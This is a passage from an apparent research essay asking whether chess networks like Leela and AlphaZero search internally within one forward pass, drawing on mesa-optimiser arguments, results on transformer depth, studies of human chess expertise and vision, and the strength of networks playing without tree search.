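| Varieties N | Best x | Cost f(x) | Training's share per variety | Total per variety | Total with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 900 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search inside the network contributes almost nothing when there are two varieties, but nearly everything when there are 60. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which gave plants simple fixed responses but some animals brains that can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met.

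N is hard to estimate for chess. Nearly every middlegame position is new, which suggests an enormous N, but a knight fork works much the same way in millions of them, so positions do not need completely different policies. The researchers acknowledge that N is vague and that the network's computing power limits x. That limit may be low in a single forward pass.

Some of their other conditions favour search in Leela's network, and others count against it. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to search, but Leela's network carries nothing over from one position to the next. A bias towards short descriptions favours optimisers, whereas a penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance, and a fixed number of layers strictly limits running time. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that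 solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser.

They also expected a network to benefit less from searching internally when a hand-written search program runs around it. This seems right for a network rewarded only for the whole engine's results. But AlphaZero's policy is trained to match the search's conclusions by itself, so it benefits from anticipating them no matter how much the engine will search later.

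Reachability is perhaps the most important condition, because gradient descent makes small improvements and can build a search procedure only if the unfinished parts already improve performance. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested what happens when the unfinished parts do not help. They gave networks graphs in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre, and asked for the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches look alike near the centre, so a network has to trace the connection to do better than chance. Each network trained on a single branch length and received credit only for the final answer.

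A small eight-layer transformer learned to trace three steps but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. Large language models trained on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but those trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, so they could carry out a longer procedure than they could discover in training. Xu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work in which small transformers were trained on short and long problems together and learned to trace at least 15 steps.

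Chess training looks more like the mixed training. Self-play games contain mates in one, two and three moves, and looking ahead one more half-move often improves a prediction a little. Gradient descent could therefore lengthen look-ahead gradually, if the network has enough capacity.

### Fifteen layers and 42,875 lines

A sceptic can argue that a forward pass cannot carry out a search because it has a fixed number of steps and the number of chess positions to examine grows too quickly. With about 35 legal moves in a position, White's move, Black's reply and White's next move produce 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 lines. A 15-layer network that examined one position per layer would examine only 15 positions.

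A layer updates all 64 squares at once, so it does not have to examine positions one at a time. But the network's memory is also limited. Leela's network has 768 numbers for each square, or 49,152 at any layer, barely more than one for each line. If a stored board took one number per square, the network could hold at most 768 boards, with no room for other information. Conventional engines save work by skipping replies that cannot affect the choice, but even with perfect move ordering, 1,259 lines remain.

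The network therefore probably can't search every line to a depth of three half-moves, but it might be able to search a few. If the early layers picked out three promising moves and the two most dangerous replies to each, later layers would have only six lines to follow, and they could follow them in parallel. AlphaZero's own search is also selective. The numbers don't show whether the network looks ahead along a few lines or compares them.

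A transformer also doesn't necessarily need a separate layer for each half-move. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph that the prompt describes in full. Suppose each node stores a list of the nodes that can be reached from it in two steps. Combining the lists stored by those nodes gives the nodes that can be reached in four. The distance roughly doubles with each layer, so a transformer with five layers can look 5 steps ahead, one with ten layers can look 129 steps ahead, and one with fifteen can look 4,097 steps ahead.

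*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers learned to merge paths in this way when given suitable training data, storing for each node the set of nodes reachable from it. The task became harder for them as the graphs grew, and larger networks did no better.

This method is less suited to chess for two reasons. First, the prompt in these experiments lists every connection, and Ma and Sojoudi's basic construction gives each token a list of numbers that grows in proportion to the number of nodes. A chess network receives only the current board and has to work out later positions itself, in a fixed amount of space. Second, a path through a graph needs only one good continuation at each step, while a winning line in chess has to work against every reply. Joining two half-length attacks, as the method joins paths, may therefore fail if the opponent can deviate between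 them. Doubling might still work for forced lines, in which the opponent has only one sensible reply at each move.

### What theorems about fixed depth imply for chess

Computer scientists have also proved general limits on transformers with a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, explains that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers immediately, without intermediate steps, and calculates with realistic precision. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple logic gates, including majority-vote gates, with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most researchers believe that many problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

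These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. A circuit with very few layers could in principle play chess perfectly by giving every position its own gate, though it would need something like 10⁴⁴ gates, too many to build. The theorems would apply directly only to a transformer with a fixed number of layers that had to play on larger and larger boards.

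They do suggest which resources matter most. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can determine whether a path connects two nodes of a graph if the number of layers grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of layers, a network probably needs a width that grows faster than any power of that length to solve problems outside TC⁰. By analogy, adding a few layers might improve a chess network's ability to look ahead more than adding a great deal of width, although no theorem guarantees this for an 8 × 8 board.

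The limit disappears when a system can feed its results back into itself. A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly, so the number of steps depends on how long it runs. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also take more steps, since each word it writes becomes input to the next pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that when the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length, one kind of transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. If the number grows only logarithmically, the transformer stays within TC⁰.

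Writing out the steps makes search easier because the text records what has already been explored. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce several tree-search methods exactly if its input contains the search so far, because each pass then only has to choose the next position to visit. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough for a full search that follows one branch, backs up at a dead end and tries another. They also proved that gradient-based training on suitable written examples can teach a two-layer transformer to do this on graphs it has never seen. In the branching-graph experiments, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their backtracking, and the models learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates.

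In a chess engine, the hand-written tree search supplies both the loop and the record.

### Search during training or during play

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*, Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture gave a different reason to expect heuristics. He distinguished two ways to arrive at a good action. A direct optimiser works out the best action when it meets a situation, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortised optimiser gives a learned answer in one step, as a network trained by amortised search does.

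A direct optimiser can play chess with only the rules and a great deal of computing power, and it plays better the longer it runs. An amortised optimiser needs millions of games, and more computing power during training only brings it closer to the answers in its data, so a perfectly trained copy of Stockfish searching for 50 milliseconds would reproduce that engine's mistakes. Far from the training data, an amortised optimiser depends entirely on how well its network generalises, and Millidge doubted that current networks could generalise arbitrarily far.

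His distinction suggests that search during a chess network's training leaves little need for search afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that when developers use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, it is usually better to work out good heuristics in advance. Millidge added that a fixed forward pass lacks the repetition and branching that tree search requires, so a powerful search would be hard to build inside one.

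He was unsure of this, and allowed that the best way to predict the answer to some problems may be to solve them. He pointed to findings that language models can learn to fit straight lines to data in their input, so they might be running an iterative method inside a forward pass. One commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* thought he was too confident that direct optimisation needs recurrence, since nobody knows what the range of possible feed-forward networks contains. They added that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that the models probably do something close to search. Another commenter correctly replied that heuristics could produce the same behaviour, because training would have selected them for producing it.

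A better reason to expect look-ahead is that the result of a search often depends on details that matter only several half-moves later, such as the pawn on h6 that ruins the knight sacrifice. A network that reproduces such results on new boards must respond to the same details. It could learn each case separately, but the number of cases multiplies with every half-move, while the rules for how a move changes the board stay the same. If a network keeps matching the search on long and unfamiliar lines, it is simpler to suppose that it applies those rules in sequence than that it has learned every case separately.

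This argument depends on how closely the network matches the search. A network that gets most short tactics right but misses the long ones might be using either method. Hubinger and colleagues went further and predicted that if a plain DQN agent could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. A DQN agent is a network that learns by trial and error to estimate the value of each action, with no search program attached. The argument from new positions supports the claim that a network follows one line of moves, but gives little reason to think it compares several. Even if that argument succeeds, it does not establish the tree search they predicted.

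### Predictions that separate the hypotheses

A chess network might use only heuristics, follow a few future lines, or compare alternatives by their consequences. These possibilities would lead us to expect different results in four kinds of test.

| Test | Heuristics only | Look-ahead along a few lines | Search over alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing steps with the same weights | Little gain once the features are in place | Gains until the line is complete | Further gains as it examines more alternatives |
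| Longer winning lines | Accuracy depends on how familiar the pattern is | Accuracy falls beyond a certain length | Accuracy falls with length and with the number of plausible alternatives |
| Unusual positions | Errors wherever familiar features mislead | Better results if the line is forced | Better results even when several replies need checking |
| Changes to stored future moves | No specific effect on the choice | The choice changes when the followed line changes | The choice also changes when a rejected line changes |

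The effect of extra computation is hard to test in Leela because its forward pass always has the same length. An experimenter can read off a provisional move after each layer, but improvement from one layer to the next could come from better features as easily as from deeper look-ahead. Recurrent networks allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can run the same weights for more steps.

A steady decline in success as problems get deeper is weak evidence unless the problems are carefully matched for how common they are in training, because longer combinations are also rarer there. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts an experiment in which OpenAI's programming model Codex had to combine simple text operations, and its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation. A system that carried out the steps in order and often made mistakes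 would show this pattern, but so would one that relied on familiar combinations. The kind of mistake can be more informative. When Xu and colleagues gave their language models longer branches than those in training, most wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, where a backward trace would end if it stopped too soon.

Unusual positions distinguish search from pattern recognition only if the experimenter knows what makes them unusual. A system that searches still relies on learned patterns to choose which moves to follow and to judge the resulting positions, so it can also fail if the position is strange enough. The most useful test positions have strange features but a short, forced solution, because search can still find the solution from the rules of movement when learned associations no longer hold.

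Causal tests such as activation patching give the most direct evidence about how a network chooses a move, since heuristics and look-ahead can produce the same move but should depend on different internal information.

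## Recognition and search in human chess players and human vision

Psychologists have studied recognition and search in chess players since the 1940s. Their results show how much skill players keep when they have little time to search, but not what a neural network could compute in a single forward pass, because a person can go back over a position as often as time allows.

### What de Groot's grandmasters did differently

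The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they looked for the best move. His subjects included some of the world's best grandmasters, and he published the results in 1946. Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and compared the two sets of results in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998). In the table, "experts" are strong amateurs just below master level and class B players are three grades below masters. Move quality runs from 0 for a losing move to 5 for the winning one, and depth is in half-moves.

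| Average per player | De Groot: 5 grandmasters | De Groot: 5 experts | Gobet: 12 masters | Gobet: 12 class B players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Positions mentioned | 35 | 31 | 58 | 34 |
| First moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Mean depth | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Greatest depth | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

De Groot's grandmasters chose far better moves than the experts, but they considered about as many positions and looked barely any further ahead. They reached the good moves sooner. In de Groot's judgement, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

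The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that a sample as small as five players per group could easily have hidden a real difference in search. Gobet's larger sample partly supports him. Mean depth rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, but the number of positions and the greatest depth did not differ reliably between the grades. The deepest line, at 23 half-moves, came from a player two grades below the masters. Gobet suggests that this player kept going because he could not judge the positions he was reaching.

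Gobet also checked how much of the masters' advantage could be explained by search. Ratings accounted for 29.2 per cent of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 17.6 per cent after he removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions considered. Recognition probably explains part of that 17.6 per cent, but he had no direct measure of it.

How far players search also depends on the position. White's advantage in de Groot's position is visible within nine half-moves, so strong players had little reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster. Their strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players, including six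 grandmasters, on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the researchers still thought de Groot had been broadly right.

All these studies depend on what players say aloud, and a player may consider a line without mentioning it. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues avoided this problem in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) by fitting a model of search to people's moves in a simpler board game. They found that players look further ahead as they improve. De Groot's result therefore holds only in a weaker form. Strong players search deeper, especially when the position requires it, but the difference in depth is often too small to explain why their moves are so much better.

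### Chunks and templates

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed an explanation of how masters see good moves so quickly. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. His advantage evidently came from knowing what chess positions look like rather than from a better memory in general.

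Chase and Simon concluded that masters store familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king behind its pawns might be one chunk, so a master who remembers a handful of chunks can rebuild most of the board. Their theory, quoted at length in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018), also holds that recognising a pattern brings an associated move to mind for consideration, so recognition acts as a heuristic in the sense used for chess networks.

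Later work corrected several details. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon found that stronger players remember even random positions slightly better. Chase and Simon had assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, which is too slow to explain experts' performance. Holding objected that chunks of a few pieces are too small to indicate a particular move. Gobet and Simon responded with templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. A template for an opening might leave one knight's square unspecified and also store plans and an evaluation.

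Chunks and templates do not replace search. Gobet stresses in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that, in Chase and Simon's theory, players recognise patterns in every position they imagine as well as the one on the board. Recognition therefore proposes moves and evaluates the resulting positions, as AlphaZero's network does. This could deepen search, because ready-made moves make it easier to look further, or shorten it, because a reliable evaluation makes it safe to stop. A small difference in depth between masters and amateurs is weak evidence against search, because masters may learn much more from each position they examine.

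Recognition can also misdirect search. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar idea kept even experts from finding the better one, although the strongest players were less susceptible. A player who keeps returning to the same candidate move gains little from searching, even with unlimited time.

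### Taking away the time to think

If chess skill is mostly search, strong players should become much weaker when they have to move quickly. Three studies tested this and reached opposing conclusions.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had to divide his time between the boards, while each opponent played only one game. Including four matches added later, his median performance was 2682 Elo, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Gobet and Simon considered this only slightly below his usual strength and concluded that recognition contributes much more than looking ahead.

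Critics estimate the loss at about 100 points and dispute that this is slight. A player rated 100 points above another should score about 64 per cent against them, and at the time such a fall would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth. Even so, a player who can perform at that level with a fraction of the usual thinking time must rely heavily on recognition. But the study covers only one, exceptional player, and he could still search for longer on the boards that needed it.

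Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings, even though players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. This shows that the best players at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess, but not that they play fast chess nearly as well. If blitz made every player 300 points weaker, their order would not change and the correlation would be perfect.

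Blitz also leaves some time for search. In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), Chang and Lane found that players make most moves very quickly and spend considerable time on the important ones. For example, a player with five minutes who makes 35 of 40 moves in three seconds each has 39 seconds for each of the other five. Chang and Lane also found that stronger players calculated more, and more accurately, so some of Burns's 81 per cent may reflect skill at searching.

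In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured the quality of moves directly by comparing grandmasters' games from six rapid tournaments in Monaco with slow games between the same players. The players had under 30 seconds a move in the rapid games and about three minutes in the slow ones. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial and took it as evidence that search is important.

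Gobet replied that players had lost more than five-sixths of their time and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, as one would expect if they relied mainly on recognition. Rapid games at Monaco lasted about 49 moves on each side, so the increase amounts to one extra blunder every five or six games. That could easily decide a tournament, but it is a small change in how well people play. Gobet's more serious objection is that nobody had counted weaker players' blunders in the same way, so the figures cannot be converted into a loss of strength. The program also detected only large tactical errors, whereas several small errors often decide games between grandmasters. The count also depends on the program used. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) examined the same rapid games with a stronger engine and counted 7.21 blunders per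 1,000 moves.

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) varied how long players could consider a position and found that experts chose better moves in complex positions when they had more time. Weaker players also benefit from thinking. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) reports that weaker players were more prone to error in tactics than in long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. This fits the expectation that search is most valuable where a few forcing moves decide the game.

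The largest study, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025), covers 12.5 million online games. For each position, the researchers compared the move Stockfish chooses after looking one half-move ahead with the move it chooses after looking 15 ahead. They measured the benefit of search as the difference in winning chances between the two moves. In ten-minute games, players thought for about 6.7 seconds longer when search would improve their chances by 40 percentage points than when it would not improve them. This relationship was stronger among better players.

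Players cannot know exactly what they will find before they search, so they must pick up on some sign that a position needs more thought. The data do not show whether that sign comes from the position itself or from the first line they try, and Russek and colleagues do not assume that players consciously weigh the benefits of searching against its drawbacks. But if experience teaches players to notice such positions, recognition also helps them decide when to search.

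### Seeing in a single sweep

Vision offers a more direct test, because researchers can record from the brain cells involved in recognising an object. Ngo used the visual cortex as his example of powerful thinking without search. Yudkowsky suspected that its later stages might search for an explanation of the image.

People often recognise things too quickly for a long search. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrical activity on the scalp already differed between pictures with and without animals. Signals have to pass through many stages of processing in that time, so many researchers modelled rapid recognition as feedforward, meaning that information passes only forward from one stage to the next.

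In *Evidence That Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested whether feedforward processing is enough for object recognition. They found hundreds of images that monkeys and humans recognised better than a feedforward network did, and matched them with control images that were equally easy for the primates but that the network also handled well. They then recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for objects, and measured when the object could first be decoded from its activity as reliably as the animals identified it. This happened about 30 milliseconds later for the images the network handled poorly than for the controls. Since the two sets were equally easy for the primates, general difficulty does not explain the delay.

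The obvious explanation is recurrence, in which activity feeds back into the same or earlier stages and the brain processes the image again. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) added causal evidence in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate Ventral Stream for Robust Core Visual Object Recognition*. They used a drug to silence part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with the visual areas. The later activity in the inferior temporal cortex was then a less accurate guide to which object was shown, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the images that take longer to resolve.

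Recurrence is weak evidence of search, since a delay of 30 milliseconds shows only that extra processing took place. If a dog is partly hidden by a fence, the visual system might detect an ear and some fur on the first pass, then use these on the second to interpret a faint edge as the dog's back. Each pass improves a single interpretation without having to compare the dog with another candidate, such as a fox. A search would make that comparison. To establish that the visual system searches, researchers would need the same kind of evidence as in a chess network. They would have to find both candidates in the neural activity and show that strengthening the rejected one changes the answer.

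The extra processing need not involve a loop. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks predicted the late activity better than shallower ones did. Shallow networks with recurrence also predicted it better. The hard images seem to require more processing steps, which a brain can get by reusing its circuits and an artificial network can get by adding layers.

In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked over 500 people which pictures showed the same object from different angles. People did much better than the vision networks of the time and spent longer on the harder cases. They had several seconds and could move their eyes freely, so they could have been comparing candidates one by one, which would be search. Longer viewing times alone cannot establish that they were.

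The human evidence supports the view that expertise is mostly recognition and that search helps most in hard or unusual cases. It does not show that recognition alone could produce a master, because no experiment on people has removed search completely. Kasparov could pause to think at a difficult board, and a blitz player can save half a minute for a critical move.

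## How well chess networks play with the tree search switched off

Unlike a grandmaster's planning, a chess engine's search can be switched off, leaving the network to choose the moves. In policy play, the network runs once and the engine plays the move with the highest probability. In value play, the network evaluates the position after every legal move, and the engine plays the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. Value play still includes an external search one half-move deep, so policy play is the purer test of a single forward pass.

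### DeepMind's network of 2024

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known result of this kind in February 2024, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Their largest network has 16 layers and predicts Stockfish's value for a move. The engine runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. This resembles value play, but the network receives only the current board and the name of the move, so it has to compute what the move changes.

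In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, the engine reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is correct. AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent using 400 search simulations per move.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same engine's rating was only 2299. The researchers offer three possible reasons. People resign lost positions while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling any network of this kind a "grandmaster". They point out that nearly all the evidence against human opponents comes from online blitz, where ratings run well above over-the-board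 ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Jenner guessed that Leela's policy network would rate around 2400 on the international chess federation's scale, where a grandmaster needs 2500.

Some of the DeepMind engine's weaknesses arise because the network evaluates each board in isolation. It cannot see earlier positions, so it may allow a draw by repetition. It can also fail to finish a won game, because its training data gave every forced mate the same value of 100 per cent. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6, but it chose another knight check that mates in five. On the next turn it may switch to a different plan, and each delay gives it another chance to make a mistake.

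Ruoss and colleagues added code to deal with both problems. The code scores an immediate repetition as a draw, and it lets Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gives each of them a more than 99 per cent chance of winning. The engine therefore had a little help from search in positions it was already winning.

The network was also weaker than Stockfish, the engine whose evaluations it was trained to predict. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs and solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles. By October 2024 the paper had its present title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which describes the method better because Stockfish had done the planning in advance.

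### Leela's networks without search

Leela's developers replied the same month with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), which compares Leela's networks with DeepMind's on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Leela's newest transformer solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's network did. It used policy play, which runs the network once for each move played, whereas DeepMind's network was run once for every legal move.

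Monroe and colleagues later held a tournament with 200 games between each pair of engines, fixing the rating of DeepMind's network at 2299 for reference. A 191-million-parameter version of Leela's transformer reached 2374 by policy play and 2466 by value play. Its policy play used less than 2 per cent of the computation that DeepMind's engine used per move. A convolutional Leela network of about the same size reached only 2096 by policy play, so the transformer design probably accounts for much of the improvement.

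This was still the strongest search-free network in August 2026, when Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve it. It had learned to imitate search in positions that a searching engine reached, but a network playing without search reaches different positions. So they had it play itself using only its policy, and adjusted it using its own estimates and the game results. About 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and its rating by at most 17 points.

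They also trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. A network can therefore get better at tactics while getting weaker over a whole game. Look-ahead should matter most in tactics, so a high rating is weak evidence that a network looks ahead. Jenner, too, attributes a lot of Leela's strength to very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

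### What the search program still adds

Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and an older, convolutional Leela network in the same tournament, each with and without search. The table gives each version's rating, followed by the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Engine | Policy play | Value play | Search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777; 56.1% | 1992; 82.0% | 2470; 95.6% |
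| Leela (convolutional) | 2292; 88.6% | 2418; 95.9% | 2858; 99.6% |

Search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy play and 566 to Leela's. A player rated 566 points below an opponent should score about 4 per cent against them. But networks have improved so much that Leela's transformer, rated 2466 for value play, roughly matches AlphaZero with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from different tournaments.

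Longer searches widen the gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine rated 1658 by policy play and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns diminish, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 computer rating list that rates the complete engines Leela and Stockfish at 3444 and 3652. These lists use their own scale, so the difference between 3444 and 2374 does not measure how much search adds to Leela's strength.

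A small search helps so much partly because, when the network picks a wrong move, it often ranks the right one just below it. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 6,840 puzzle positions in which Leela's transformer chose a wrong move. In 71 per cent of them, the right move was its second choice. A tree search guided by the same policy would try that move early and evaluate the positions that follow.

Without search, a strong chess network can occasionally miss a checkmate in one move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a higher probability, 35.8 per cent, to a pawn capture. Such failures are extremely rare, as the network finds more than 99.9 per cent of mates in one.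 A search of a single half-move would avoid this one, because a program that tried the queen capture would find that the game was over.

A network that reliably tried out every legal move internally would not miss a mate in one, and it would gain little from value play. Value play raises the rating of Leela's transformer by 92 points and its puzzle accuracy from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent. This is good evidence against a thorough internal search, but a selective search that follows only a few lines, sometimes the wrong ones, could still produce the same mistakes.

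### More training in place of more search

If a network can absorb the results of searches, extra training should make up for less search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved copies at various stages, and had the copies play each other with searches of between 1 and 512 positions.

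On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. An engine that needed to examine 225 (15 × 15) positions per move could therefore play equally well by examining one, if it had 100 times as much training and its network stayed the same size. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so easy, because training has to improve play in every position, while a search has to find a good move in only one.

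Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight, but found that strength rose smoothly with computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. The smooth rise fits Ngo's picture of gradual deepening better than the sudden change that Soares expected. But overall strength would also rise smoothly if a network acquired look-ahead abruptly in one kind of position after another.

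*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) investigated which uses of search matter most in MuZero. Like AlphaZero, MuZero uses search to produce the policy's training targets, to choose the actions that generate the training data, and to choose actions in play after training. The researchers removed some of these uses and tested the resulting versions on eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

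A version that looked only one step ahead to make its targets, and never searched to choose an action, had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search only to make targets raised this to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps most in learning, because it provides better targets and better experience to learn from. Planning just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. They also found that planning alone was not enough for an agent to generalise strongly to new situations.

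Both studies show that a network can keep much of the benefit of search after the search program is removed. This benefit could take the form of finer heuristics or of a search within the layers. In either case, the policy should play strongly and improve with more training. An external search should also still help, because heuristics make mistakes and 15 layers cannot do the work of hundreds of forward passes. Ratings alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations, even at grandmaster level.

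Adding layers looks like a better test, because a longer internal search should need more of them. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of different depths but kept the total number of parameters the same, so the deeper networks were narrower. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 per cent with 8 layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. A commenter on Jenner's post took this as a sign that ordinary training struggles to build longer look-ahead in a network that cannot reuse its layers, but the loss of width might explain the levelling off just as well.

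### Longer mates and composed problems

Comparing the same network's play across different kinds of position is more informative. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's transformer on forced mates in one to five moves from Lichess, with 20,000 positions for each length up to four and 4,465 for mates in five. The network had to play every move correctly, starting afresh on each new board.

A longer mate offers more opportunities for error, so some decline in the solve rate is inevitable. A rough correction is possible because, after the right first move of a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four, which it solves 77.2 per cent of the time. Dividing its 58.0 per cent solve rate for mates in five by 77.2 per cent suggests that it finds the right first move about 75 per cent of the time, assuming that these mates in four are as hard as the others.

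| Length of the mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move correct (estimate) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

The first move itself therefore seems to get harder to find as the mate gets longer, which would fit a network that follows lines of limited length. However, nobody has compared short and long mates whose positions are equally familiar to the network.

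Composed chess problems led to the opposite result. The commenter who had suggested that Leela might store the knight sacrifice on g6 as a single pattern devised a test that compares the network's chosen move with its value output. If the network chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value output should show an almost certain win, but the value could remain low if familiar features merely suggested the move.

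The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association of problem composers, discarded those with invented rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept 1,895 in which only one move wins. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. Composers usually design problems to be hard to guess, so familiar patterns should help less than in ordinary games.

Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and did better on longer mates. The critic suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves for clever ideas. The network's average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40 per cent in the mates it solved and 30 per cent in those it failed, regardless of the mate's length. In problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even when the network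 chose the winning move.

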